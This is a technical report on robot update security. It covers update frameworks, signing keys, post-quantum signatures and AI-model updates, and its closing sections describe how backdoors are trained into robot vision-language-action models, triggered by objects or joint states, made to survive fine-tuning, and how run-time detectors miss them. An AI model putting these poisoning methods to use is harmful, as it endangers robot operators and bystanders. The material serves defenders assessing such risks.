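|---|---|---|
| The network only | 0 | 0 |
| The director and its keys | 0 | Only where the thief is also on the robot's internal network |
| Both servers, with the image repository's targets and root keys offline | 0 | Same |
| Both servers and the image repository's targets keys | 10,000 | Those in all 10,000 robots |

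### SUIT manifests for small controllers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a format called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines its central element, the manifest. This is a compact signed file that describes the firmware, where to find it and which devices it fits.

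A manifest also contains simple commands. For a type B motor controller, the commands might confirm the controller's type, copy the firmware into spare storage, compare its hash with the expected one and run it. The controller first verifies the manifest's signature, then checks that the manifest applies to it, fetches the firmware, installs it and verifies the result. It can use the same manifest for secure boot each time it starts. Every manifest has a sequence number to prevent rollback.

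Moran and colleagues conclude that an attacker who takes over the server storing the signed manifests can at most deny service. That includes withholding an update, which a robot can't detect from sequence numbers alone.

RFC 9019 describes the overall architecture, and RFC 9124 lists the information a manifest needs. Both are older informational documents, so neither is a standard. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved the manifest format as a proposed standard. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* lists the June 2026 draft as awaiting publication because a document it refers to isn't ready.

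SUIT works well for a device with one small processor and little memory, such as a simple window-cleaning robot. TUF is a better choice for a robot vacuum with a full operating system, if every unit of a model gets the same software. Uptane is worth its extra server when robots contain many controllers from several suppliers and the maker has to choose software for each robot.

The delivery company could also combine Uptane and SUIT. Uptane doesn't prescribe a file format and lets weak controllers add extra checks, so a motor controller could make Uptane's partial check and also require a SUIT manifest signed with an offline key. A thief with the director's keys and access to the internal network could then no longer install malicious motor firmware.

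### A computer search for flaws in Uptane

Uptane depends on many rules about which files to compare and when to stop, so the design itself could contain mistakes. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) searches for them by turning version 2.1 of the standard into a formal model, a mathematical description that software can examine exhaustively.

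The team used Tamarin, which analyses cryptographic protocols, to determine whether an attacker on each connection could forge messages, only replay old ones, or do neither. They built those abilities into a second model, then used Kind 2, a model checker, to search it for any sequence of events that broke a security rule, such as "a controller never installs an older version".

The team tested eight rules under nine threat models. One has no attacker, one has an attacker who controls the network outside the vehicle, and one has an attacker who controls the internal network as well. Four more add stolen keys in stages: the director's keys, then the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys, then its targets keys, and finally its root keys. In one of the last two, the attacker has the key the primary uses to sign its reports, and in the other, the attacker has tampered with the software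 before it reaches the repositories.

Eight rules and nine threat models give 72 combinations. Makers can also leave out any of four optional features, so testing every choice separately would have taken 72 × 2⁴ = 1,152 runs. Kind 2 made this unnecessary because it can work out which features have to be missing for an attack to succeed. The programs settled 69 of the 72 combinations. They did not determine, for example, whether an attacker on the internal network without any stolen keys can roll a controller back when the maker uses all four features.

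The analysis focused on secondaries that make only the partial check, where Uptane is weakest. It found 11 attacks, which the team counts as six new vulnerabilities and five known ones. The six are apparently three new attacks and three old ones that need a less powerful attacker than previously thought.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Apparent status |
|---|---|---|
| Send the director an old report from the whole vehicle | The outside network | New |
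| Slip one controller's old report into a new vehicle report | The internal network | New |
| Roll back software that lacks two kinds of version number | Network access, no keys | New |
| Freeze a controller | Network access, no keys | Easier than thought |
| Roll back a controller | The internal network and the director's keys | Easier than thought |
| Install malicious software | The internal network and the director's keys | Easier than thought |
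| Forge a vehicle report when the director doesn't check signatures | The outside network | Known |
| Forge a vehicle report with the primary's key | The outside network and that key | Known |
| Order incompatible versions | The internal network and the director's keys | Known |
| Leave a vehicle with incompatible versions installed | The internal network | Known |
| Install software for other hardware | The internal network and the director's keys | Known |

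The freeze attack is probably the most worrying for robot operators, because earlier work had assumed that it required stolen keys from both repositories. The attacker blocks time messages to a controller, so its clock stops and old metadata never expires. The standard was unclear about what a controller should do without the time, and the accompanying guidance recommended continuing in one passage and stopping in another. A robot that stops doesn't get the update either, but it can report a fault, whereas a frozen robot treats its old software as current.

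The attacks with old reports exploit a gap in the director's check. Each report contains a number, and the director checks that it has not received that number before. If an attacker intercepts a report and delivers it a month later, the number is still new to the director, so the report passes and the director chooses software based on the robot's state a month earlier.

The Uptane standards body accepted the findings and worked with Lorch and colleagues on corrections. They report that version 2.1 fixed both attacks that used old reports, but that the freeze attack was still an open issue. Uptane 2.1.0 recommends that the director check the time in each report, which would expose a delayed one. But it still lets a controller fall back on the last verified time, so makers should limit how old that time may be.

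### What the proofs leave out

Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) analysed a different design, UniSUF, in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*. UniSUF prepares a signed package for each vehicle, containing encrypted instructions and the keys to decrypt the software. Using another protocol checker, ProVerif, the team found that UniSUF met its requirements for secrecy, authenticity, freshness and the order of steps. They proved by hand that every update eventually ends.

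The UniSUF proof does not show that UniSUF is safer than Uptane, because it relies on much more favorable assumptions. Hagen and colleagues assume that all connections except one are secure, that each vehicle has only one controller, and that no component has been compromised. Lorch and colleagues, by contrast, give the attacker stolen keys and control of the internal network. An operator therefore can't learn from the UniSUF proof what happens after a break-in at the maker.

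The Uptane analysis models only one primary and two secondaries, and it leaves out delegation, which the delivery company would need for its motor supplier. Neither analysis covers a maker that signs malicious software by mistake, except that Lorch and colleagues confirmed that tampering with software before it reaches the repositories defeats nearly every rule.

Programmers can also leave out checks that a proof relies on. Lorch and colleagues found no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane to test. The one in Automotive Grade Linux, a shared operating system for cars, omitted parts of the metadata check. Hagen and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues had earlier run attacks against a reference version of Uptane on real hardware. Its defences worked against the attacks tested, but freeze attacks became possible when an implementation skipped the expiry checks. A maker's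 claim to "use Uptane" is therefore weak evidence of security without tests of the actual robots.

### Robots on sale without signed updates

Several robots on sale lack the single signature that this section started with. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found by analysing code that the Hypershell exoskeleton's updates are unsigned and protected only by a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to catch transmission errors. A good 16-bit checksum fails to detect random damage about once in 65,536 times, but an attacker can alter the firmware and compute a new checksum to match.

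The HOBOT window cleaner's Bluetooth update service accepted data from researchers without checking for a signature. They sent only harmless test data, so they did not establish whether the robot would run altered firmware. The maker also delivers genuine updates over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could replace them.

Unitree encrypts its update packages, but AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that every robot can compute the key from values in its own software and in the package. As with the shared key in the Philips Hue lamps, anyone who extracts those values can make packages that the robot can't distinguish from genuine ones. The package contains a hash labelled as a signature, but anyone can compute a hash. Andreas Makris, who also co-discovered UniPwn, found the flaw, which appears to affect all of Unitree's current robots. A tool for altering packages is public.

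An altered package could replace a Unitree robot's entire operating system or install a back door that survives later updates. When AHA! published the flaw in February 2026, it knew of no publicly documented way to insert altered packages into the update process without the owner's knowledge. The flaw was scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity on the assumption that an attacker has local access and a user takes some action. An attacker who got into Unitree's update servers could presumably reach many robots, but that would take a second break-in. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

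AHA! suggests that Unitree verify signatures instead. A maker in this position should do that first, because version numbers and expiry dates are useless if an attacker can rewrite them. Release counters and hardware identifiers should come next, since they add only a few bytes to each update and stop two of the easiest attacks. Expiry dates take more work, because the maker has to keep signing new files for as long as the robots are in service.

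With the maker's permission, a buyer can test much of this on one parked robot. The robot should refuse a genuine update from last year, a genuine update for another model, and an update with one byte changed. The buyer can then block the robot's access to the time and to new metadata for longer than the timestamp is valid. The robot should report that it can no longer confirm that its software is current.

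## Keeping and replacing signing keys over a robot's lifetime

The maker of the delivery robots needs working signing keys for 12 years. In that time, release engineers will leave, hardware security modules will fail, and somebody may steal a signing key or find a way to forge signatures without it. If the maker can't replace a key remotely, it has to keep trusting that key or send technicians to 10,000 robots.

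### From the key ceremony to a rehearsed replacement

The maker creates its most important keys, which in TUF and Uptane are the offline root and targets keys, in a key ceremony. This is a scripted session in front of witnesses who can later confirm that nobody made a secret copy. A careful maker follows roughly this procedure:

1. At the ceremony, use a computer that has never been online and hardware security modules from sealed packaging. Each module generates its own key pair and releases only the public key. The witnesses write down a hash of each public key.
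2. Give the modules to different people in different buildings, and have the robots require signatures from k of the n keys, for instance two of three.
3. Create separate keys for testing. Robots for sale must contain only production public keys. The last test in the factory should be an update signed with a test key, which the robot has to refuse.
4. Before signing a release, have each signer compute the file's hash on a separate computer and compare it with the hash the others got.
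5. Record every signature in a public log.
6. Replace the keys on a schedule, and rehearse an emergency replacement every year on a few parked robots, including the oldest.

Rehearsals mostly turn up routine problems, such as a signer who has forgotten a PIN or a robot from the first production year with no room for a longer public key. The maker can fix these in an ordinary week, but during a break-in each one could delay the response by a day.

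### The chance of a theft over 12 years

Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing any particular key, an invented figure that is good enough for comparing designs. The chance that a single key is stolen within 12 years is then 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5%.

Under a two-of-three rule the thief needs at least two keys. If p is the chance that the thief has any given key, the chance of having two or more is

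3p²(1 − p) + p³

If the maker never replaces the keys, p reaches 0.215 after 12 years, and the formula gives the thief about an 11.9% chance of having at least two of them. If the maker replaces all three every year, the thief has to get two in the same year. Then p is 0.02, and the chance is about 0.12% a year, or about 1.4% over 12 years.

| Signatures required | Keys never replaced | Keys replaced yearly |
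|---|---|---|
| One of one | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Two of three | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Three of five | 7.0% | 0.1% |

Replacing a single key every year doesn't make theft less likely, but it limits how long a thief can use the key. Signing thresholds and key replacement work much better together than separately.

These figures assume that the theft of one key doesn't make the theft of another more likely. But the keys often share a building, an administrator or a model of security module. The Infineon flaw of 2017 let attackers compute private keys from public ones, so it could have exposed three keys at once even if they were stored separately. If there is a 0.5% chance each year of an event that exposes every key, the chance over 12 years is 5.8%. That raises the two-of-three figure with yearly replacement from 1.4% to about 7.2%, and moving to three of five would lower it only to about 5.9%. The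 maker would gain more by buying modules from two manufacturers and making sure that no single person can access two of them.

The signature threshold also has to be lower than the number of keys, so that updates can continue if a key is lost. If the robots required three of three signatures, a fire in one office could destroy a key and end all updates.

### A robot that returns after five years in storage

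When the maker replaces its root keys, it publishes a new root file that lists the new public keys. Enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign this file. A robot that trusts the old keys can therefore check the change without asking anyone else.

Suppose a robot goes into storage in 2029 with version 3 of the root file and comes back in 2034, when version 8 is current. It can't check version 8 directly because it doesn't have the public keys for its signatures. Instead, it downloads version 4 and checks it with the keys in version 3, then uses the keys in version 4 to check version 5, and so on until the server has nothing newer. Versions 4 to 7 have expired, but the robot still accepts them because it checks the expiry date only on the last file. The maker has to keep every old root file available for as long as any robot might need it, but it can destroy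 the old secret keys as soon as their holders have signed the next version.

A robot in storage still trusts the 2029 keys, so destroying them matters. A thief with two of those keys could offer the robot a false version 4 and make it follow a different chain of versions. The 1.4% figure applies only to robots that keep up with the key changes. The delivery company should give the others their first update at a depot, over a cable, from a computer that already holds the genuine files.

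The chain of root files protects the update channel, but secure boot depends on what the factory wrote into the chip. If the factory wrote the fingerprint of only one key, no root file can replace it. Some chips have several key slots and fuses that permanently disable a slot. A maker that wants to change its boot key every three years needs at least four slots for a 12-year robot. An operator also needs a way to confirm the change remotely. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, the separate root-of-trust chips in its data-centre equipment can report a hash of their key-revocation fuses, and a robot could do the same.

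### PKfail and the test keys nobody replaced

In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models, from makers including Acer, Dell and Supermicro, relied on test keys. Binarly called the problem PKfail, after the platform key, which controls who can change the list of software a PC is allowed to start. The firmware supplier AMI had given makers sample platform keys for testing and expected them to substitute their own before selling anything. Many makers shipped the samples anyway, in firmware dating back as far as 2012, even though some had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The secret half of one key leaked on a public code-sharing site, in a file with a four-character password.

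Anyone with that key and administrator access to an affected PC could approve malicious start-up software, which would survive reinstalling the operating system. Makers issued firmware with new keys, but owners had to install it, and discontinued models may never get an update.

The affected PCs started normally with AMI's test key, so ordinary testing never exposed the mistake. The factory test in the procedure above would have caught it, because they would have accepted the test-signed change. Comparing the public keys in the finished product with the hashes from the ceremony would also have caught it, and a build system can do that automatically for every release.

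### ShadowHammer and malicious software with genuine signatures

Between June and November 2018, attackers used ASUS's update servers to deliver a malicious version of ASUS Live Update, the program that keeps the company's computers current. The file had a genuine ASUS signature, and separate test keys would not have prevented the attack. The security firm Kaspersky made the attack public in March 2019 under the name ShadowHammer. It found that more than 57,000 of its customers had the malicious version and estimated that the total might exceed a million. The attackers were targeting only about 600 of those machines and had written their network addresses into the code. ASUS released a clean version and a tool for checking whether a computer was a target.

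The malicious file was a 2015 ASUS program with code inserted and a new signature. Kaspersky's researchers thought this meant the attackers could reach the system that signed ASUS's software but not the one that built it. If so, the key could have stayed inside a security module throughout.

Reproducible builds would have let the signers check what they were signing. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Two release engineers can then build version 58 on separate computers and sign only if their hashes match. The 2015 program with extra code inside it could not have been built from any ASUS source code, so honest signers would have refused to sign it. But the check works only if people make it before every signature, so it doesn't help when a signing service approves files automatically. It also doesn't help when someone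 has put the malicious code into the source itself.

A transparency log helps when attackers get around the signers. It is a public list to which its operator can only add entries, and the robots refuse any update without proof that its hash is on the list. The log stores the hashes in a tree, so a robot can confirm that a file is among about a million entries by checking 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If ASUS computers had required such a proof, the attackers would have had to publish the hash of their malicious file, and ASUS could have found the unapproved entry by comparing the log with its own list of releases.

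The log therefore reveals misuse of a key only if someone checks it, and it doesn't prevent the misuse. An hourly automatic comparison might raise the alarm the same morning, but if nobody reads the log, the entry could go unnoticed for all five months. The maker can also have its robots wait a day after an update appears in the log before installing it, which gives staff time to object but also delays urgent fixes. An attacker who controls the log might show the robots one list and the maker another. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign the current state of the log, and the robots check those signatures too.

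For a fleet, the log also exposes updates meant for only a few machines. Even a malicious file for a single robot outside a power station has to appear in the public log before the robot will install it.

### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft had trouble with Secure Boot because it had set the certificates it created in 2011 to expire after 15 years. Most Windows PCs use these certificates to check start-up software. Two expired in June 2026 and a third in October. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023 and distributed them mainly through Windows updates.

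PCs that missed the replacement certificates still start, because PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks start-up software. But they can't accept new start-up software, or new lists of banned software, if Microsoft has signed them only with its newer keys. These PCs become less secure while appearing to work normally. One of the new certificates had to be signed with each PC maker's platform key, so a maker that had closed or lost its key could not sign it.

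A robot that strictly enforced the expiry date would have failed to start, which would be worse, particularly since a robot just out of storage may not know the date. For start-up checks, a maker should normally ignore expiry dates and rely on key revocation and version counters. It can enforce the dates in the update channel, where a robot that finds only expired files keeps running and reports a fault.

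Makers should also choose a certificate lifetime long enough to cover the last robot they will build with it. A 15-year certificate issued in 2026 expires in 2041, which is late enough for a delivery robot that enters service this December and retires in 2038. But if the factory is still installing that certificate in 2031, robots built that year with the same service life will need it until 2043, two years after it expires.

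### Choosing quantum-safe signatures for robots sold now

Nearly all software signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the secret key from the public key, which every robot contains. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, but a forged signature is useful only while some machine still accepts it. The risk therefore depends on the last year in which a robot will trust the old algorithm, which could be 2038 for a robot sold now.

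In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-DSA, its main quantum-safe replacement for current signature schemes. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reported that NIST also standardised SLH-DSA as a fallback that uses different mathematics. Two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, are also quantum-safe and were designed for uses such as firmware signing.

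| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Signer must track used keys | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256, for comparison | 64 | 64 | No | Elliptic curves; not quantum-safe |
| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 1,312 | 2,420 | No | Structured lattices |
| ML-DSA-87, the largest version | 2,592 | 4,627 | No | Structured lattices |
| LMS, height 20 | 56 | 1,772 | Yes | A hash function |
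| XMSS, height 20 | 68 | 2,820 | Yes | A hash function |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 | 7,856 | No | A hash function |

Key and signature sizes hardly matter on a robot's main computer. A root file with three ML-DSA-87 keys and four signatures (two from old keys and two from new ones) takes about 26 KB, so 12 yearly files total about 315 KB. The same file would be a serious problem on a motor controller with 64 KB of memory, where LMS is attractive for its small public keys and signatures.

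LMS and XMSS build a large key from many small ones. Each small key can safely sign only one message, and a tree of hashes like the one in a transparency log combines all their public halves into a single short public key. A tree of height 20 has 2^20, or 1,048,576, small keys. If the maker ships 144 updates over 12 years and needs ten signatures for each, it uses 1,440 of them, about 0.14%. But if each of the 10,000 robots needs a freshly signed metadata file every day, the supply runs out in 105 days. LMS is therefore suitable for releases and root files, but ML-DSA is a better fit for daily metadata. Stacking several trees would provide enough LMS signatures for both, but the busy update server would then have to track which keys it had used.

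The main danger is an error in that record. If a signer uses a small key twice, an attacker may be able to combine parts of the two signatures and forge a third. Suppose a module fails after 500 signatures and an engineer restores a backup from signature 430. The next 70 signatures would reuse old keys. The maker should give each module its own tree, list every tree in the root file, and never restore a backup. SLH-DSA needs no such record, but its signatures are longer. It is a sensible choice for a small maker that doesn't trust itself to keep the record.

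### The lattice results and the separate warning

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results on lattice cryptography that one of its Claude models had found. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for the kind of structured lattices that ML-DSA depends on. For one family of problems, its running time grows like n^O(log n), where n measures the size of the structured parts. Cryptographers had expected an attack's running time to grow far faster, so making n larger adds much less security than they had thought.

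A newly formed panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding more structured parts, so the speed-up doesn't carry over directly. NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

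The results still weaken the case for relying on lattices alone until 2038. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic itself concedes lower long-term confidence in structured lattices, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate quantum-safe signature scheme, and NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. No product in use depended on HAWK, but a maker that had built it into a chip would have been stuck with it.

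The more urgent warning came on 2 December, when the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced that AI companies had told the government about other, unpublished findings that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. It advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-safe cryptography, and singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because these may be difficult or impossible to update later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that a joint statement with two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

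The agencies did not name the weakened systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) looks at which algorithms the NSA tells organisations to look for, and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256 and Ed25519, both common choices for signing software. This is only one expert's reading, though a careful one. Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from P-256.

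If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power could calculate the signing key from the public key in any robot, and the key ceremony and security modules would offer no protection. A two-of-three rule would also fail if all three keys used the same curve. The maker can guard against this by mixing algorithms, for example with one LMS key, one ML-DSA key and one RSA key, so that an attacker who broke one algorithm would still lack a second signature. CIRG likewise recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and choosing the highest security level each application can support.

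Where quantum-safe signatures aren't available yet, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap. But RSA may not last long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, a paper of 23 November describes using AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

The official migration dates are further off than the warning might suggest, and they bind government bodies more than robot makers.

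| Who | What | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases generally have to meet the NSA's current list of algorithms | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Quantum-safe key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Quantum-safe signatures | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies, remaining systems | Full migration | 2035 |
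| UK guidance | Plans; priority systems; everything | 2028; 2031; 2035 |

The federal dates come from a June 2026 memo described in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, and the British dates come from Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. These dates may soon change. NIST had planned to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves by 2030, and Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish a faster timetable, though it has given no new dates. A delivery robot sold this month would still be in service three years after the latest of the current deadlines.

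Changing the signature algorithm is harder than changing a key, because a robot's current software can't check signatures made with the new algorithm. The maker first has to ship an update, signed with the old algorithm, that adds support for the new one. It then publishes a root file with the new keys, and later a second root file that removes the old ones. Until a robot has installed the second file, anyone who can forge the old signatures can still take it over. A robot that stays in storage until the old algorithm is broken can't tell the genuine first update from a forgery, so it needs a technician. The maker should therefore start while the old algorithm is still secure. For makers that have already switched to ML-DSA, Keegan Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that systems using it need no immediate change and that a rushed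 replacement could introduce mistakes.

### Verification code that nobody can change

An update can't add a new algorithm to the first code a robot runs. Manufacturers usually build that code into the chip as read-only memory (ROM), because anyone who could rewrite it could switch off every later check. Any flaw in it is therefore permanent. In 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift found one in the start-up code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, though Apple's later chips don't appear to have it. The affected devices will have the flaw for life, but an attacker needs physical access to exploit it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. That requirement would protect a delivery robot less than it protects a phone.

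Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported that Claude had found a flaw in Caliptra's firmware update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. Signatures offer little protection in that case, however well the maker guards its keys. The flaw is now patched, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

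Whether a patch reaches chips already in robots depends on where the flaw is. A similar flaw, possibly the same one, was in Caliptra's ROM. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* explains that the ROM checked new firmware in memory that an intruder could still alter before the chip loaded it. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), published in August, rates the flaw as medium in severity because an attacker already needs extensive access to the machine. It adds that the chip would still report the original firmware to anyone who checked what it was running. Correcting the ROM's source code protects chips that have not yet been made. For existing chips, the maker can only try to use other hardware or software to block access to the memory where the firmware is checked.

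In an outside review, NCC Group (2023) examined Caliptra for 30 person-days and confirmed that the developers had fixed everything it found. The ROM flaw is in code for a newer mode of the chip, and that code was probably written after the review. A buyer should therefore ask which version of the ROM a review covered and which version is in the robot.

Some choices made in the factory can't be reversed later either. The specification for Caliptra, which the industry group CHIPS Alliance hosts, includes a setting that determines whether the ROM checks firmware with an elliptic-curve signature alone or with an LMS signature as well. A robot maker that wants quantum-safe start-up checks needs chips set to check both. The specification also provides 128 bits of fuses for the version counter that stops rollback of the main firmware. If each increase burns one fuse, a maker that planned 144 monthly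 updates and raised the counter each time would run out after ten years and eight months, so it should raise the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw.

Researchers will also get better at finding flaws in ROM code during the robot's life. The Caliptra flaw is a logic bug, a mistake that breaks one of a program's unstated rules, often without causing a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a test with 21 known bugs. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, while the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have remembered some of the bugs from their training data, but on the nine that no model recognised when asked, the score still rose from zero to five. Caliptra's code is public, so attackers can run the same kind of search. A maker should run it before the chips go into production, while it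 can still fix any flaws.

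## Checking updates to the robot's AI model

Engineers can search source code like Caliptra's for flaws before release, but nobody can reliably tell what a learned model will do by reading it. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern robot model has billions of them. Retraining may change nearly all of them slightly, so a reviewer learns almost nothing by comparing the old file with the new one.

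The files are also large. OpenVLA, a widely studied open robot model, has 7 billion weights. At 16 bits each they take up 14 GB, and sending them to 10,000 robots means 140 TB of downloads. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every round of retraining or compression produces a new file to hash and sign.

The team that trains a base model usually isn't the team that deploys it, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The delivery company would probably fine-tune (further train) another company's base model on recordings from its own robots. The robots then send back more recordings for the next round. Someone who tampers with the base model or the recordings can change how the robots behave without breaking into the update channel, because the maker itself will sign the resulting model.

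### Backdoors in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For a robot arm, each movement is typically seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model. The model works normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object.

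*BadVLA* (May 2025) assumes that the attacker controls the training, as a company that trains models for others would. The attacker first trains the image-processing part of the model until the trigger drastically changes its output, then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean images only. The rest of the model never learns to handle the changed output, so the robot's movements drift off course when the trigger appears.

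All the BadVLA experiments ran in simulation, with OpenVLA tested on a set of arm tasks called LIBERO and another model, SpatialVLA, tested in a simulator called SimplerEnv. When the trigger was a block of pixels, OpenVLA completed 95% to 96.7% of its tasks without the block and none with it, and a red mug was almost as effective as a trigger.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, October 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that needs less access and gives the attacker more control. The researchers only added recordings to the training data. In each one, a person steered the simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic warning label and put it down on the right, instead of following its instruction. These recordings made up 10% of the data, or about six for every 50 genuine ones.

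When the box was present, a model called π0 did this in 97.0% of simulated runs, and OpenVLA did it in 58.4%. Without the box, both performed about as well as unpoisoned models or slightly better, so they would have passed an ordinary performance test.

Newer attacks need even less. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) works with 1% poisoned data in simulation. *State Backdoor* (2026) used recordings from real arms, and its trigger is a state of the robot's joints, which nobody would spot in a camera image. *FlipVLA* (2026) changes selected bits in the finished weights, without interfering with training. A signature check would catch the change in the stored file, but not if an intruder changed the weights in memory after the check.

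### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Evidence conflicts on whether the BadVLA attack survives further training. The BadVLA paper reports that after the poisoned model was trained further on other LIBERO tasks, the attack succeeded 71% to 100% of the time on those tasks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BadVLA models on clean data, and average attack success on LIBERO fell to 31.7%. They argue that BadVLA lasts only if the attacker can influence the customer's training. They were presenting a rival attack, INFUSE, so they had some interest in BadVLA performing poorly.

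INFUSE's backdoor survives fine-tuning because it sits in parts of the model that fine-tuning changes little. The researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the image-processing and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. After clean fine-tuning, a backdoor in the stable parts had an attack success rate of 95.3% on LIBERO, compared with 10.8% for a backdoor in the parts that change most.

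They also tested INFUSE on a physical Franka arm, with a blue mug as the trigger, and reported attack success of 79.8%. That figure needs some unpacking. Both papers calculate attack success as

(1 − a/b) × (c/d)

where a and b are the task success rates of the poisoned and clean models with the trigger present, and c and d are their success rates without it. For knocking over an object, the four rates were 8%, 45%, 44% and 46%, which gives 78.6%. Across the three tasks, the poisoned arm succeeded in 28.3% of attempts without the mug and about 5% with it. The effect is real, but even the clean model failed about 70% of the time, so an operator could easily have mistaken the backdoor for ordinary clumsiness.

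A maker therefore shouldn't count on its own fine-tuning to clean a base model. Training works much better once someone knows the trigger. *TMT* (2026) trained poisoned models to produce the same movements in a scene with and without the trigger. In simulation, task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%.

### Detecting a backdoor while the robot works

The same paper is mainly about a detector that works without prior knowledge of the trigger. It learns from normal runs what the model's internal values usually look like and how they change from layer to layer, then raises an alarm when either is abnormal. The table gives results on tasks the detector had not seen. The last column applies the false-alarm rates to the delivery company, assuming 20 deliveries per robot per day. Nobody has tested whether the rates measured on robot arms also hold for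 deliveries.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs with a false alarm | False alarms in 200,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, simulated | 100% | 0.57% | 1,140 |
| GoBA, simulated | 83.4% | 8.57% | 17,140 |
| DropVLA, simulated | 73.6% | 0% | None expected at the measured rate |
| GoBA, physical WidowX arm | 100% | 0% | None expected at the measured rate |

The perfect score on the physical arm is limited evidence of the detector's accuracy. The arm apparently made about 60 normal runs, and a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of normal runs would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 60. A simpler detector also scored perfectly on the arm, even though it caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs in simulation, so the physical test may have been easier than the simulated one.

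DropVLA makes the arm open its gripper, and the alarm came on average almost six decisions after the trigger appeared. An arm holding a knife may have dropped it by then. The detector also can't learn which layers to watch until it has caught an attack on a familiar task. Before that, only the check on the model's input is available, and that check alone caught 15.2% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks.

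Other detectors look for a suspicious patch in the image. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds a small region that strongly affects the model and masks it. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) masks such regions and fills them in. Both teams report large drops in attack success without retraining. But when the TMT researchers ran TrustVLA against GoBA, it caught 18% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 51% of normal ones. A patch detector also has nothing to mask if the trigger is the position of the robot's joints. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes backdoors that evaded all three defences tested against them in simulation.

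Run-time detectors are worth testing, but I would not let one stop a robot in traffic on its own.

### What a model signature covers

A signature on a model, as on any other file, shows only who released it and that nobody has altered it since. A model with a valid signature can therefore still contain the kind of backdoor these detectors are meant to find.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing AI models. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. A maker can sign with its existing keys and certificates, or use Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login.

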